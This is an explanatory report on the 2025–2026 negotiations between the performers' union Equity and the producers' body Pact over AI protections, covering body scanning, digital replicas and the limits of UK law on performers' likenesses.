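# Pact's January 2026 offer to Equity on AI protections for UK performers

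## The union, the producers and the January 2026 offer

Late on Monday 19 January 2026, Pact sent Equity new wording on AI for the contracts under which most performers work in British film and television. Equity is the UK trade union for actors, stunt performers, dancers, singers and other performers. Pact, the Producers Alliance for Cinema and Television, is the trade body that negotiates for most UK film and television producers. Equity had set that Monday as a deadline. A month earlier, its film and television members had said overwhelmingly in a ballot that they would refuse digital scanning on set, in which cameras record a performer's face or body to build a 3D model of it. The two sides met on the Tuesday and agreed to keep negotiating in good faith, according to the Equity statement that makes up most of BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026).

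Equity wanted the standard contracts, which had no rules on what producers may do with scans and recorded performances, to include some now that software can make new material from them. Pact had offered some rules before January, but the two sides disagreed about how far the rules should go.

### Equity, Pact and their agreements

Equity had more than 40,000 members, including performers and stage managers, according to *Equity and Pact Start Negotiations for New UK Artist Agreements* (2024), by the production payroll company Entertainment Partners. Far fewer had a direct stake in this dispute, as Screen Daily reported that 7,746 had worked under a Pact agreement since 2021. Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, spoke for the union throughout. Pact represents independent producers in talks with broadcasters and unions. Besides Equity, it has agreements with the crew union Bectu, the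 Musicians' Union, Directors UK and the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, all listed in Pact's *Engaging in Collective Agreements & HR Issues*.

A collective agreement is a set of terms that a union and employers negotiate once and then use in each worker's own contract. Film performers particularly need one because they move from producer to producer, often for a few days' work at a time, and hardly any of them could bargain alone over rest breaks, travel pay and repeat fees.

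Pact and Equity's 64-page *Pact Equity Cinema Films Agreement 2021* (2021) covers feature films. Each organisation recognises the other as the sole representative of its side. A producer who hires an actor issues an individual contract, the "form of engagement", which sets terms such as the fee and dates. Both parties treat that form as incorporating the collective agreement, so the actor automatically gets the rest of its terms. Every performer also authorises Equity to negotiate changes on their behalf and is bound by the changes it accepts. In the agreement's first year, minimum pay was £147 a day or £588 a week, though actors could negotiate much more.

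The agreement protects minimum pay more firmly than most other terms. A producer and an actor may change most clauses by "special stipulation" in the individual contract, as long as total pay for the engagement, excluding fees for later uses of the film, is at least the sum of the minimums. Only four provisions cannot be changed, including holiday entitlement and the penalty for late payment. Equity complained in 2024, Entertainment Partners reported, that American streamers and studios offered higher rates in return for exemptions from parts of the agreement. The same practice could weaken AI protections, because a consent clause does little for a performer if the producer can pay for an exemption in the individual contract.

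"The Equity–Pact agreement" refers to several agreements. Pact lists a cinema agreement dated 2021, a separate agreement for supporting artists (extras), and a television agreement dated 2019 that also covers programmes for subscription streaming services. Press reports usually say the two sides last negotiated their terms in 2021. That is right for films, but Pact's list dates the television agreement two years earlier. Pact (2021) announced in March of that year that the film talks were finished and that the new agreement would apply from 6 April, with fees rising by 2% a year.

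Together these agreements cover a very large part of the industry. Fleming said in December 2025 that 90% of film and television was made on them, and in January 2026 that 95% of British productions were. Both figures look like a negotiator's round numbers, but nobody on the producers' side seems to have disputed that coverage is broad. Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections* explained that the agreements also set the minimum terms for contracts that Apple, Netflix and Disney+ use in the UK. American companies therefore have an interest in the outcome. Equity has a separate agreement with TAC, the Welsh independent producers' body, for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. Its members in Wales approved new terms in a vote reported in Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*.

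The cinema agreement has 40 clauses and 11 appendices, and none of their headings mentions AI. The closest is an appendix on "capture performers", people whose movements or facial expressions a device records as data for making a digital character. A producer must hire such a performer on the agreement's terms if the director gives them specific direction, the recording captures their face, and the result is a particular role in the screenplay. The appendix gives examples of work exempt from this duty, including recording the data of a static model, which the drafters called "cyberscanning". Both sides therefore knew about scanning by 2021, but they mentioned it only as an exemption.

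Other clauses are indirectly relevant. The actor gives the producer every consent needed under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 for the "fullest use" of the actor's work, in perpetuity, and signs over the rights in it. But unless the actor agrees otherwise, the producer may record a performance only for the film named in the contract and use it only there, apart from listed exceptions such as publicity. On films under two of the agreement's three payment options, performers share a royalty of 3% of the receipts from any way of exploiting a recording that was unknown in 2021. These clauses all concern recordings of what an actor actually did, so none of them clearly covers a digital replica, a computer-made version of an identifiable performer that shows something the performer never did.

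### Eighteen months of talks

The talks that led to the January offer began in 2024. Entertainment Partners reported on 1 August that formal negotiations had started, that the two sides would meet every fortnight, and that they hoped to reach a deal by the end of September. Relations were good and talk of a strike had died down.

Equity had made five demands. It wanted a substantial rise in basic pay and rules on AI. It also wanted to reform secondary payments, the further fees performers receive when a production is sold on, repeated or kept available after its first period of use. Equity proposed basing these fees on how long a streaming platform keeps a production available instead of on how many people watch it. It wanted its guidelines on self-tapes, the auditions that performers record themselves at their own expense, to become binding. Its final demand was for fair contracts, which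 meant curbing special stipulations and securing suitable hair and make-up for performers of every ethnicity.

The September target passed without a deal, and talks on AI moved slowest of the five subjects. By late June 2025, more than a year after Equity had submitted its claim, Pact had made no counterproposal on AI. An open letter to Pact drew 1,472 signatures, according to Televisual, including those of Tamsin Greig, Emma D'Arcy and Nicola Walker. The signatories said that they would not accept a deal without key AI protections, and that thousands of performers on Pact productions had been scanned without giving informed consent.

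Pact proposed AI terms at some point in the following six months, and in December described them as consistent with those in force in other countries. C21Media's *Equity gives update on AI dispute with Pact* reported that the two sides had spent months on a framework modelled on the deal that SAG-AFTRA, the American screen performers' union, won after its four-month strike in 2023. Fleming wanted the British terms to "build on, not merely replicate" the American ones. According to Sky News' *Actors vote to refuse digital scanning on set as concerns grow*, the talks had by then made significant progress on digital replicas and on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters not copied from any one identifiable person. The talks had stalled on training, which means using recorded performances or scans as data for an AI model to learn from.

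The two sides described the talks differently that month. Rumney (2025), in *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*, told Pact's members on 4 December that the negotiations had been constructive overall. Two weeks later Fleming said that 18 months of talks had ended in stalemate. These accounts could both be accurate, since talks on five subjects can go fairly well while one of them is stuck. But AI was not the only unresolved issue, as Fleming was also asking for "significant movement on royalties" and a package of modern terms and conditions.

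Pact set out its case in a statement to several news outlets. A spokesperson said that most productions do not scan their cast, and that where scanning does happen, as in productions with special effects, the practice is much older than generative AI. According to Pact, producers tell performers when and why they are scanning them, most often for editing, and follow the law on how to treat and store the results. Pact said it had offered Equity the kind of AI terms that performers elsewhere already had, but that Equity was holding out for "future-facing protections" that went beyond safeguards with a record of working. Screen Daily reported that Pact resisted those protections because it is hard to agree terms for such an uncertain future. C21Media reported that producers also objected to the extra administrative and legal work at a time when the industry was shrinking and broadcasters were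 commissioning much less.

The cinema agreement supports the point that scanning came before the present wave of AI, and Fleming conceded another part of the case on BBC Radio 4's *The Media Show* shortly before the deadline. Fleming said Pact's main argument in the talks was that the technology Equity worried about did not exist yet or was not widely used, and that Pact was probably right about independent British productions. But American productions shoot in Britain on the same agreements, and Fleming expected the rest of the industry to follow their practice. Fleming predicted that if performers waited, producers would tell them in three years that the technology had become a normal part of the job and ask why they were objecting now. Fleming also said that Pact, when pressed, could not really explain how producers were using scan data.

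Both sides accepted that the technology was unsettled, but they drew opposite conclusions from this. The history of the agreements lends Fleming some support. The parties last completed a film agreement in the spring of 2021, and nearly five years later it was still in force and did not mention AI, so performers who leave a subject for the next round of negotiations may wait a long time. This does not show that Equity's particular proposals were workable. Neither side published its draft clauses, so an outsider cannot check whether Equity asked for too much.

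### What Pact offered in January

Neither side published the wording that Pact sent on 19 January, and the public learned about it only from a few sentences by Equity. Equity said the wording dealt with disputed AI protections and improved on Pact's earlier proposals, but Fleming said it did not "cover everything we've asked for". On 20 January the two sides met to discuss the revised terms and the further improvements Equity wanted, and Fleming called the meeting constructive. The coming talks would cover AI, royalties and residuals (both of them secondary payments), pay, self-tapes and fairer contracts. Those are the five demands of 2024, and none seems to have been finally settled.

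Equity did not say which of the disputed terms had improved. Training is the most obvious candidate, because the AI talks had stalled on it a month before, but Pact could instead have made concessions on the details of replicas or synthetic performers, where there had been progress but no final text. Fleming's remark that the offer was incomplete is consistent with either possibility.

Pact does not appear to have commented publicly on the offer itself. *Actors' union offered better deal over AI protections*, a Sky News report carried by the local radio station Vibe 107.6, and BroadwayWorld's article both quote Fleming at length and nobody from Pact. The closest thing to an account from the producers is the end of Pact's earlier statement, which said that it had assured Equity it would "keep the dialogue open as things develop". Equity called the offer "improved", but Pact may well have seen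 the new wording as a normal step in a negotiation that it had been calling constructive all along.

It is also unclear why Pact moved. Fleming credited Equity's members, saying their vote had "focused the minds of producers". The timing fits his account, since the wording arrived on the last day Equity had allowed. A refusal to be scanned would also have hurt productions that rely on visual effects. But the two sides were already due to resume talks in January, and Adrian Wootton, chief executive of the British Film Commission, had promised in December that the commission would liaise with both of them in support of an agreement. The vote probably made some difference, but only Pact's negotiators could say how much, and they have not done so publicly.

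Fleming warned that Equity was still prepared to hold a statutory ballot if it decided that the offer was not good enough and Pact refused the protections that performers needed. A UK union must win a statutory ballot before it can lawfully call industrial action. The December vote had been an indicative ballot, which tests members' readiness for industrial action without authorising it. Any action would have affected "upcoming productions". Morning Star's *Actors hopeful for AI protections* reported the warning alongside the union's welcome for the new wording.

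Equity did not accept Pact's offer, but took the wording as grounds for more talks. The existing agreements stayed in force until the two organisations agreed on a full text. The cinema agreement runs until one side ends it with three months' written notice or both agree to amend it, so Pact's draft could not by itself change anyone's contract. An actor scanned on 21 January had the same contractual protection as on 18 January.

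In June 2026, SAG-AFTRA's members ratified a new American agreement with stronger AI terms. The Canary (2026) reported that Equity was seeking the same protections from Pact and would accept nothing less. After the American deal, Fleming said the union hoped to be in the closing weeks of its own negotiations (quoted in *AI and the creative industries*, a note on the dispute by the law firm Wiggin), but they continued for months.

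In November 2026 the talks produced a three-year deal covering AI, pay and working conditions, which Equity put to almost 8,000 members (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). The union recommended a yes vote, and the online ballot ran from 16 November to noon on 30 November.

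## Body scans and digital replicas

Equity's members had said they would refuse to be scanned, but most of the union's argument with Pact was about what producers may do after a scanning session. Some of it concerned digital copies that can be made without one.

### Inside the scanning rig

Bertie Carvel, an actor in *The Crown* and a member of Equity's screen and new media committee, described being scanned to Sky News (*Actors vote for strike action over AI concerns*, 2025). The actor stands in a studio or mobile pod, surrounded by hundreds of cameras that take thousands of pictures within seconds. For Carvel, the pod has sometimes been in a muddy field on location. Specialist companies often bring portable rigs to the set so that actors can step in and out without holding up the shoot (Creative Bloq, *The secrets of 3D scanning*). One such company, Avatar Factory, drives its rig from job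 to job in a truck (befores & afters, *This Australian company 3D scans actors–and even chickens–inside its kitted up truck*, 2022).

The technique is photogrammetry, the measurement of shapes from photographs. The pictures overlap, so a freckle appears in several of them, and software calculates its position in space from the positions of the cameras. The software does the same for a very large number of points, joins them into a surface and lays the colours of the photographs over it. Avatar Factory's rig is also cross-polarised, with filters on the lamps and lenses that cut the shine from the actor's skin. Artists can then add highlights to match the lighting of a scene.

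Scanning a single pose produces something like a statue. A part with speech or emotion needs pictures of many facial movements, so leading actors go through longer sessions than extras. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Actors?*, an actor scanned for a video game in 2022 remembered a sphere of white light and flashes, and a voice from the dark suggesting expressions, phrases and emotions. Extras may do some of this too. Alexandria Rubalcaba had worked on the Disney+ series *WandaVision* for four weeks when the production sent some extras to a trailer fitted with cameras, according to Videomaker's *Background actors worry studios will replace them with body scans*. The crew told them where to put their hands and where to look, and asked them to look scared.

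Visual effects artists then attach the model to a virtual skeleton, a set of joints that moves the model's surface. They can drive the skeleton with an actor's recorded movements, alone or combined with computer-generated ones, and can make the figure do things the actor never did.

Some rigs record movement as well as shape. befores & afters' *A step-by-step breakdown of 4D scanning* (2020) describes a test in which a booth with 16 high-speed cameras captured a facial performance as a series of 3D models, one for every frame. Kevin Sears, a supervisor at the effects company Framestore, said in VFX Voice's *Volumetric Humans Continue to Evolve* (2026) that a rig of 192 video cameras had recorded the actors playing Superman's parents in *Superman* in a single two-minute take. Framestore could choose the camera angle, distance and lens afterwards.

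A recording like that is both a scan and a performance, so the 2021 cinema agreement looks dated. Its exemption for recording a static model works for an actor holding a pose in a booth but is poorly suited to a two-minute acted scene.

After the session the photographs and the finished model remain as files, and more than one company may have copies. Carvel's question was "what happens to that model next". On *Superman* the scanning firm Infinite Realities provided the rig and Framestore worked on the recording. Pact's December statement mentioned storage but not who owns a scan or when it is deleted. American producers can own replicas and pass them on. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes a new clause under which a producer who transfers a replica to another company normally stays responsible for the performer's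 contractual protections, which suggests that replicas do change hands.

### Stunts, crowds and younger faces

Pact is right that scanning is much older than generative AI. The film-makers behind the 2003 sequels to *The Matrix* built digital versions of Keanu Reeves and Hugo Weaving for fight scenes, using laser scans of casts of the actors' faces. By 2023 big-budget productions had been making such doubles for about 25 years. Chris MacLean, visual effects supervisor on the television series *Foundation*, told *Scientific American* that the practice had become "kind of industry standard".

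A December 2025 news report by Sam Tabahriti listed the main uses as crowd scenes, stunts, de-ageing and virtual performances. A digital double can crash through a wall in place of an actor, or perform the parts of a fight that would be too dangerous to film. Visual effects artists can multiply 100 extras into a crowd of thousands. Scientific American described how they gave Harrison Ford a younger face for a flashback in *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny*. Many other uses, such as a slight change to a movement or a line, are too small for audiences to notice.

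Few of these uses would trouble most performers if the scan were used for only one film. For a long time, cost made reuse unattractive because a convincing double took a lot of skilled labour. MacLean said in 2023 that studios would not have the patience to put an extra scanned in 19th-century costume into a space suit for another production. AI has since reduced that labour. Jan Philip Cramer, a visual effects supervisor at Digital Domain, told VFX Voice in 2026 that his industry could generate crowds with AI and used AI tools for generic motion, though artists still made the main characters' action by hand. If a double costs little to adapt, an old scan of a minor actor may be worth keeping. Fleming told Sky News that Equity's best-known members had a different "big anxiety", which was that someone would make entire AI characters of them.

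### What makes something a replica

A digital replica is a computer-made version of an identifiable performer's voice, face or body that shows something the performer did not perform. A body scan is data that can be used to make one. A production can scan an actor and never make a replica, for example if it cuts the stunt the scan was meant for. It can also make a replica without a scan.

People in the industry use the words more loosely. Carvel called the 3D model itself a "replica", and American negotiators also use the term for a file that a producer can store, lock away or transfer. They do so for a practical reason: security rules would come too late if they applied only once a replica appeared on screen. But even their definitions depend on what the replica is for. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement that followed the American strike, defines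 an extra's digital replica as one made to depict the extra in a scene "in which the background actor did not actually appear".

That definition also required the extra's "physical participation", which in practice means a scan or something like it. The condition made sense when a good replica needed a booth full of cameras, but it became a weakness once producers could work from existing footage. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 American agreement gives no-scan replicas, which are made from the film's own photography, the same protection as replicas made in a booth. Creamer reported that Britain's November 2026 deal includes protections for performers' "digital likeness", and that phrase at least does not depend on how the producer made the copy.

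Footage can be enough because a few days of filming show an actor's face from many angles, with many expressions and under the film's own lighting. A technician trains a generative model on those frames until it can generate the face in new poses. Usually another performer acts the new scene, and the model replaces that person's face while keeping the expression and head movements. Vladimir Galat, chief technology officer of the mobile scanning company Scan Truck, told Scientific American in 2023 that this had already made some scans unnecessary. The method also works for people who have died, and Digital Domain was then using living actors to create performances by historical figures.

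Capturing the body is getting easier as well. Kimball Thurston, chief technology officer of the effects company Wētā FX, told VFX Voice that machine learning had brought "markerless" motion capture close to film quality. Older systems track dots or sensors on a special suit. Thurston hopes to let actors perform in costume instead.

Copying a voice takes even less equipment. A speech model learns from many speakers how to turn written words into sound. Given a recording of one more person, it can use that person's tone, accent and rhythm to read out lines they never said. Any actor with a speaking part leaves clean recordings behind. The American contract rules cover both voices and faces, as SAG-AFTRA explained to members in its *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas*.

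A performer who refuses a scan but plays the part still leaves the producer with hours of pictures and sound, which can be used to make a replica. Refusing could delay a production that soon needed a detailed double for a stunt, and that gave Equity leverage. But it could not stop a producer from making a replica without a scan, so Equity also needed contract terms that covered replicas however producers made them.

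### Five hard cases

If an actor says "Tuesday" and a later plot change requires "Thursday", an editor who finds "Thursday" in another take is doing ordinary editing. If software generates the word in the actor's voice, even that one word is a replica under the definition above. American negotiators did not want producers to seek permission for every such repair, so the 2023 memorandum requires no consent for "an adjustment in dialogue" or for changes that leave the recording "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The word "scripted" left a gap, because a producer could rewrite the script after the shoot and then alter the scene to match. Under the 2026 agreement, a script counts only if the performer had received it by the last day of performing the scene. The exemption can still cause difficulty, because changing one word can reverse what a character means.

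Dubbing is a clearer example. If artists reshape an actor's lips to form French words, the audience sees the actor do something the actor did not do, so the altered face is a replica. The voice is also a replica if software speaks the French in the actor's own voice, but not if a French actor dubs the part. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA agreed that producers could adjust an actor's lips and voice to a foreign language without asking. Three years later the two sides reversed the rule on using a replica for dubbing, for productions that start filming from July 2027. The result counted as a replica under both contracts. The negotiators changed their view of whether the performer should have a say, which is a separate question from what a replica is.

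Galat described how artists lay a star's likeness over a stunt performer's face. If the stunt is a fall from a roof, the film then contains a replica of the star, who appears to fall, but not of the stunt performer who actually fell. If the production uses a fully digital double instead, the result for the star is much the same, but the stunt performer may lose a day's work. Equity represents both, and a rule that protects only the person whose likeness appears on screen would not help the stunt performer.

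Crowds are a harder case. Editors have long copied and pasted a small group of extras to fill a stadium, a technique called tiling. Each extra did perform the cheering that the audience sees, though only once and in one seat. SAG-AFTRA and the studios left tiling out of their rules on extras' replicas. Animating a scanned extra to run, fall or fight is different, because the extra did none of those things. It is unclear whether a thumbnail-sized figure in a crowd of 5,000 is "identifiable", since a viewer could not name the person but the production could from its records. The economic effect is the same whether or not the extra is identifiable. Scientific American asked what would prevent a studio from hiring one extra in place of 100, and the American contract addresses this with a separate rule. The union's terms cover extras only up to a maximum number on a production each day, and producers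 may not use replicas in place of the extras needed to reach that maximum. In one of the contract's two schedules for extras, the 2023 talks raised the maximum to 25 for television and 85 for cinema films. Michigan Public (2023) reported that about 84,200 of SAG-AFTRA's 160,000 active members had done background work at some point, and more than 30,000 had done so in the previous year.

The definition is hardest to apply when a figure draws on several performers. American video game companies and SAG-AFTRA disagreed over this, and in March 2025 the union published a chart of both sides' proposals. Both accepted that a replica must be identifiable as a particular performer. The employers wanted the performance to be "objectively identifiable" as that person, while the union wanted contracts or other business records linking the replica to the performer to be enough. According to the union,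 the employers had confirmed that they meant one actor for one character, so a voice blended from two actors might not be covered by the rules. The union added that producers almost always blend the work of movement performers.

The union's test seems better for this kind of work. The video game actor in the sphere of light played a villain whose appearance artists had altered, so players would not recognise him. If the company later generated new scenes for the villain from the same data, he might get nothing under a test based on what players can recognise, although the company would know whose face and movements it had used. However, the union's test would require producers to keep track of every source, and it becomes less meaningful as the number of sources grows. A character that draws on thousands of people and resembles none of them is a synthetic performer, for which the negotiators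 wrote separate rules.

Between those extremes, the 2023 film contract has a narrower rule. If a producer names particular performers in an instruction to an AI system, and the resulting character has one's recognisable eyes and another's recognisable mouth, the producer needs consent from each of them. The rule would not cover a producer who got the same face without naming anyone in the instruction.

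### How often producers scan their cast

Olivia Williams, the star of *Dune: Prophecy* and an actor in *The Crown*, told the Guardian in October 2025 that productions regularly pressed her and other actors to let banks of cameras scan them on set, with few guarantees about how the data would later be used (Savage, *Actors demand control of body scan data amid growing fears over AI*, 2025). She had tried and failed to get broadly worded scanning clauses removed from her contracts. She suggested a system like nudity riders, the contract clauses that settle in advance what an actor will show in a nude scene.

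Two months later Carvel described the same pressure, saying that producers tell actors they will not get the job without the scan. The American union SAG-AFTRA similarly wrote, in answers to members' questions about the 2023 contract, that producers had already been making scans a condition of employment and had been "less open about it". Under the contract, producers could still turn down an actor who refused, but now had to give notice. This testimony all comes from performers and their unions, and Carvel was speaking as a supporter of Equity's ballot. Still, it is specific and consistent, and Pact did not deny in its statement that a producer might insist on a scan.

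Pact replied that most productions do not scan their cast. That is plausible, and it does not contradict Williams, because Pact was counting productions, and a small domestic drama counts as much as a fantasy series with a cast of hundreds. An actor who works mainly on large productions with many effects could be scanned on job after job even if most of Pact's members never hired scanning equipment.

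The performers' own figure, the "thousands" in the open letter of June 2025, is vague. Equity balloted 7,746 members, and Screen Daily quoted Fleming as saying that members made up over three-quarters of the artists on the Pact agreements, which implies at most about 10,300 artists. Even 2,000 people scanned, the lowest number that "thousands" could mean, would be nearly one in five of those artists, although the share would be lower if the letter also counted extras, who have a separate agreement. No survey appears to have measured how many British productions scan their cast or how many performers they scan. Pact's members could count the sessions they pay for, but the statement gave no number.

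Pact's assurance about informing performers concerned the scanning session, while Williams was complaining about what happens later. An actor may know that a scan is for a particular stunt but not who will hold the file in ten years. Even an accurate count of scanning sessions would miss replicas made without a scan, which a producer can create after the actor has left.

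## What UK law gives performers over their likeness

An actor who discovers a replica of that kind has no general right in their own image under UK law, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Performers must instead rely on several older rights, which Parliament and the courts created to deal with problems such as bootleg recordings and misleading advertisements.

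Most of these rights also depend on consent. A producer who has the performer's permission does nothing unlawful, and film actors give broad permission when they take a job under the 2021 cinema agreement. An actor can therefore sign away most of a statutory right in their first contract, which is the main reason Equity needed to change the contract. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so it cannot protect an actor from anyone else. Equity campaigned for a new law while it was negotiating with Pact.

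### Rights in recorded performances

Part II of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects live performances, including drama, dance, mime, music, readings and variety acts. Acting on a film set counts, since the actor performs live in front of the camera. Nobody may record a performance, copy the recording or distribute it to the public without the performer's consent. These rights apply against anyone and last 50 years from the end of the year of the performance. If a film of the performance is released within that time, the rights last 50 years from the release instead. If a sound recording is released within that time, they last 70 years from the release.

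An actor who still owned these rights could use them against a website that copied scenes from a film. The UK government had heard anecdotally that performers often license or assign the rights to the producer or director.

The rights also cover the recording, not the actor's way of performing. If someone uses AI to generate a new scene with an actor's face, the actor probably cannot rely on performers' rights, because the protected performance does not appear in the new scene. The actor may still have a claim over any copying done to build the model, but that depends on the separate rules for AI training.

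Performers also have a moral right to be named as the performer, which they must assert in writing, and another to object if someone distorts a performance in a way that harms their reputation. They cannot transfer these rights but can waive them, so a producer can ask for a waiver. When ministers introduced the rights in 2006, they applied them to live broadcasts and sound recordings but not to films, which left out most screen acting.

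Copyright in films and photographs of a performer usually belongs to someone else. The first owners of a film's copyright are its producer and principal director, and the first owner of a photograph's copyright is the photographer. The media lawyer John Enser, quoted in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), said that anyone who uses an actor's voice to make a deepfake has "probably infringed someone's IP rights". But those rights may belong to a film studio, which the actor cannot force to sue.

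### Data protection law

Data protection law covers information about identifiable living people, so it can apply to a face scan or a voice recording regardless of who owns the copyright. Its main rules, in the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), bind whoever decides why and how to use the data, such as a producer or an AI developer. That person or company must have a lawful reason for using the data and must tell people how it is used. People can ask for a copy of their data, object to some uses and sometimes have the data erased. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Equity releases AI toolkit for performers* (2023) pointed to erasure as an option for performers whom copyright does not help. Equity's 2023 toolkit included a template letter asking for the removal of content.

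Data protection law is probably the most useful existing law for scans, because an actor can invoke it before anyone has made a replica. A request for data could show what happens to the 3D model after the session, which Carvel had asked about. Digital Watch's *UK actors' union demands rights as AI uses performers' likenesses without consent* reported that Equity planned to coordinate such requests on a large scale, along with legal action, against technology companies and producers. The right to erasure matters more because, according to Inquisitr, Equity did not get a contractual safeguard on deleting replicas in its November 2026 deal with Pact.

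Data protection law does not always require a producer to get an actor's consent to use a scan of them. The producer may argue instead that it needs the scan to carry out the actor's contract, or that it has a legitimate interest in using it. If it relies on consent, the actor must have given it freely, which is doubtful when the alternative is losing the job. Stricter rules apply to biometric data, but only when an organisation uses the data to identify someone uniquely, and a company that builds a stunt double from a scan is not using it for that purpose. The law also has an exemption for journalism and art, which a film-maker could try to use.

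Enforcement is also a problem. Equity complained to the UK government that enforcement of data protection law in the courts was poor. The British Equity Collecting Society, which collects royalties for screen performers, wanted the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, to have enough resources to act on breaches. The regulator thought that "a combination of different approaches" might be necessary.

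### Passing off and trade marks

Passing off is a civil wrong that judges developed to stop one business from presenting its goods as another's. The claimant must prove that they have goodwill or a reputation in business, that the defendant made a misrepresentation likely to mislead consumers, and that this caused damage. Celebrities can use it against false endorsements. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), a radio station had altered a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine, replacing the mobile phone in his hand with a radio. Irvine, who had never endorsed the station, won. The same reasoning should apply if an advertiser makes the picture with AI.

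An actor whose endorsement has no market value would find it much harder to win a passing off claim. The law firm CMS noted that passing off rarely helps lesser-known performers or members of the public. The law also protects customers from being misled more than it protects the actor's wishes, so an actor may have no claim over a replica that deceives nobody. The UK government thought it unclear whether a song labelled as AI-generated would involve any misrepresentation. As of March 2026, no UK court had ruled on whether passing off covers unauthorised digital replicas.

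Trade marks add little. Actors can in theory register their names, signatures or even a clip of their voice, if the public associates the clip with one business. But the registration covers the particular words in the clip, so it gives little protection against a replica that says different ones. The owner can also enforce it only against use in the course of trade.

### A voice imitated without a recording

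Suppose a stranger wants a certain actor to narrate a history video but does not want to pay. The stranger uses a speech model that has never processed a recording of the actor, and adjusts the age, accent, pitch and pace until listeners mistake the voice for the actor's. The model reads a new script, and the stranger posts the video online, where it earns money from advertising.

The claim under performers' rights fails because the actor gave no performance and nobody copied a recording. The moral rights do not help, because there is no performance to distort. The 1988 Act lets authors and film directors object when someone falsely attributes a work to them, but it does not give performers the same right. A copyright claim fails too, because copyright protects works such as films and songs, not a voice. A studio could not sue on the actor's behalf, because the stranger took nothing from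 its films.

Whether a passing off claim succeeds depends on how well known the actor is and how the stranger presents the video. A famous narrator might win if viewers watched because they believed the voice was real, though a clear AI label would weaken the claim. A little-known actor would probably fail because they lack goodwill, the first thing a claimant must prove, even if casting directors recognised the voice.

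The actor's most arguable claim is under data protection law. If the stranger puts the actor's name on the video, the recording is plausibly information about an identifiable person, even though it is false. The actor could then ask the stranger and the website to remove it. If no name appears, the stranger can argue that an artificial voice resembling someone's is not data about that person, and the law on this looks unsettled. The stranger could also invoke the exemption for art, and may be anonymous or live abroad.

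Defamation law applies only if the video seriously harms the actor's reputation, and a competent history narration does not. Criminal law covers fraud and fake intimate images, but this video involves neither. The Equity–Pact agreement does not apply because the stranger never signed a contract under it. An actor of ordinary fame would therefore probably have no remedy for the loss of work that would otherwise have gone to a human narrator.

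The result could change if the stranger had fed the actor's audiobooks into the model. Copying those recordings could infringe performers' rights and copyright, although a publisher might own both. Listeners could not tell the two versions apart, and the actor might not be able to prove which method the stranger had used.

Scarlett Johansson's 2024 dispute with OpenAI was somewhat similar, though it arose in the United States. Johansson had declined to voice an AI assistant, and OpenAI then released one called Sky that sounded much like her in the film *Her*, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). OpenAI said another actress had recorded it. The company withdrew the voice after hearing from Johansson's lawyers, so no court had to decide whether she had a claim. A less famous performer would have had much less influence.

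### The government's findings and the delayed consultation

The government included only two questions about replicas in its consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses. When ministers published their conclusions on 18 March 2026, they accepted much of the performers' complaint. The government wrote that existing protections do not give most people "meaningful control of their image or voice" or access to realistic remedies. It explained that the current mix of laws dates from a time when convincing impersonations were rare and mostly concerned public figures or obvious crimes. AI has since made them cheap enough for anyone to produce.

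The government also found that authorised replicas can benefit producers and performers. Producers can save money and film scenes that would otherwise be impossible or too expensive. Performers can earn fees from work they do not physically do, avoid risky stunts and long journeys, and keep their own voices in dubbed versions. These benefits are likely to be uneven. Representatives of creators and producers told officials that the commercial opportunities were greatest for famous people, and the government accepted that performers often lose out when a replica takes their place. The producers' representatives questioned whether replicas always displace jobs.

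In March, ministers said they would consider a new right but did not commit to one. Earlier that month, a House of Lords committee had recommended new statutory protections against unauthorised replicas, according to the law firm Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026). The British Equity Collecting Society (BECS) welcomed the government's interest in a personality right, a legal right to control the use of one's own appearance, voice and manner. But it warned that a "wait and see" approach could harm performers' livelihoods.

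The next step was supposed to be a consultation specifically on digital replicas. In a written statement to Parliament on 18 March, *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to launch it "in the summer". The government repeated the promise on 15 May in its reply to the Lords, according to *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*, by the law firm Slaughter and May. On 1 September, days after a group of actors had called for a law against voice cloning, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would hold a consultation. By 30 November the culture department's target was the end of the year. The consultation does not appear to have opened by the first week of December.

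After a consultation, ministers would still have to draft a bill and find time for it in Parliament, so performers signing contracts in 2026 could not expect a new statute to protect them soon. This gave Equity another reason to seek terms from Pact, since a collective agreement could take effect without legislation.

### Equity's open letter

On 30 September, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy promised the Labour Party conference that the government would tackle abusive and non-consensual images. Equity (2026) responded the same day by calling for personality rights. Fleming argued that performers are especially exposed because recordings of their work are widely available, but said anyone could become a target.

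Two months later the union made the same demand in an open letter to Nandy. The letter collected its first signatures on 19 November through Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, an online petition, and passed 5,000 on 25 November. The press reported the letter on 30 November, the last day of the members' ballot on the Pact deal. Signatories included Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett, Judi Dench, Olivia Colman and Brian Cox. That evening, Bryant (2026) reported a total of more than 6,000 signatures in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*. Several reports described the first 5,000 signatories as Equity members, but the letter was open to the union's "members and supporters", so the total is not a count of performers.

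The letter argues that anyone can now generate a lifelike replica of another person and make it do anything. It says such replicas have already damaged performers' livelihoods and been used to spread sexualised videos of women and put false words into politicians' mouths. It concludes that everyone should have rights over their "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness" that they can use to stop malicious replicas.

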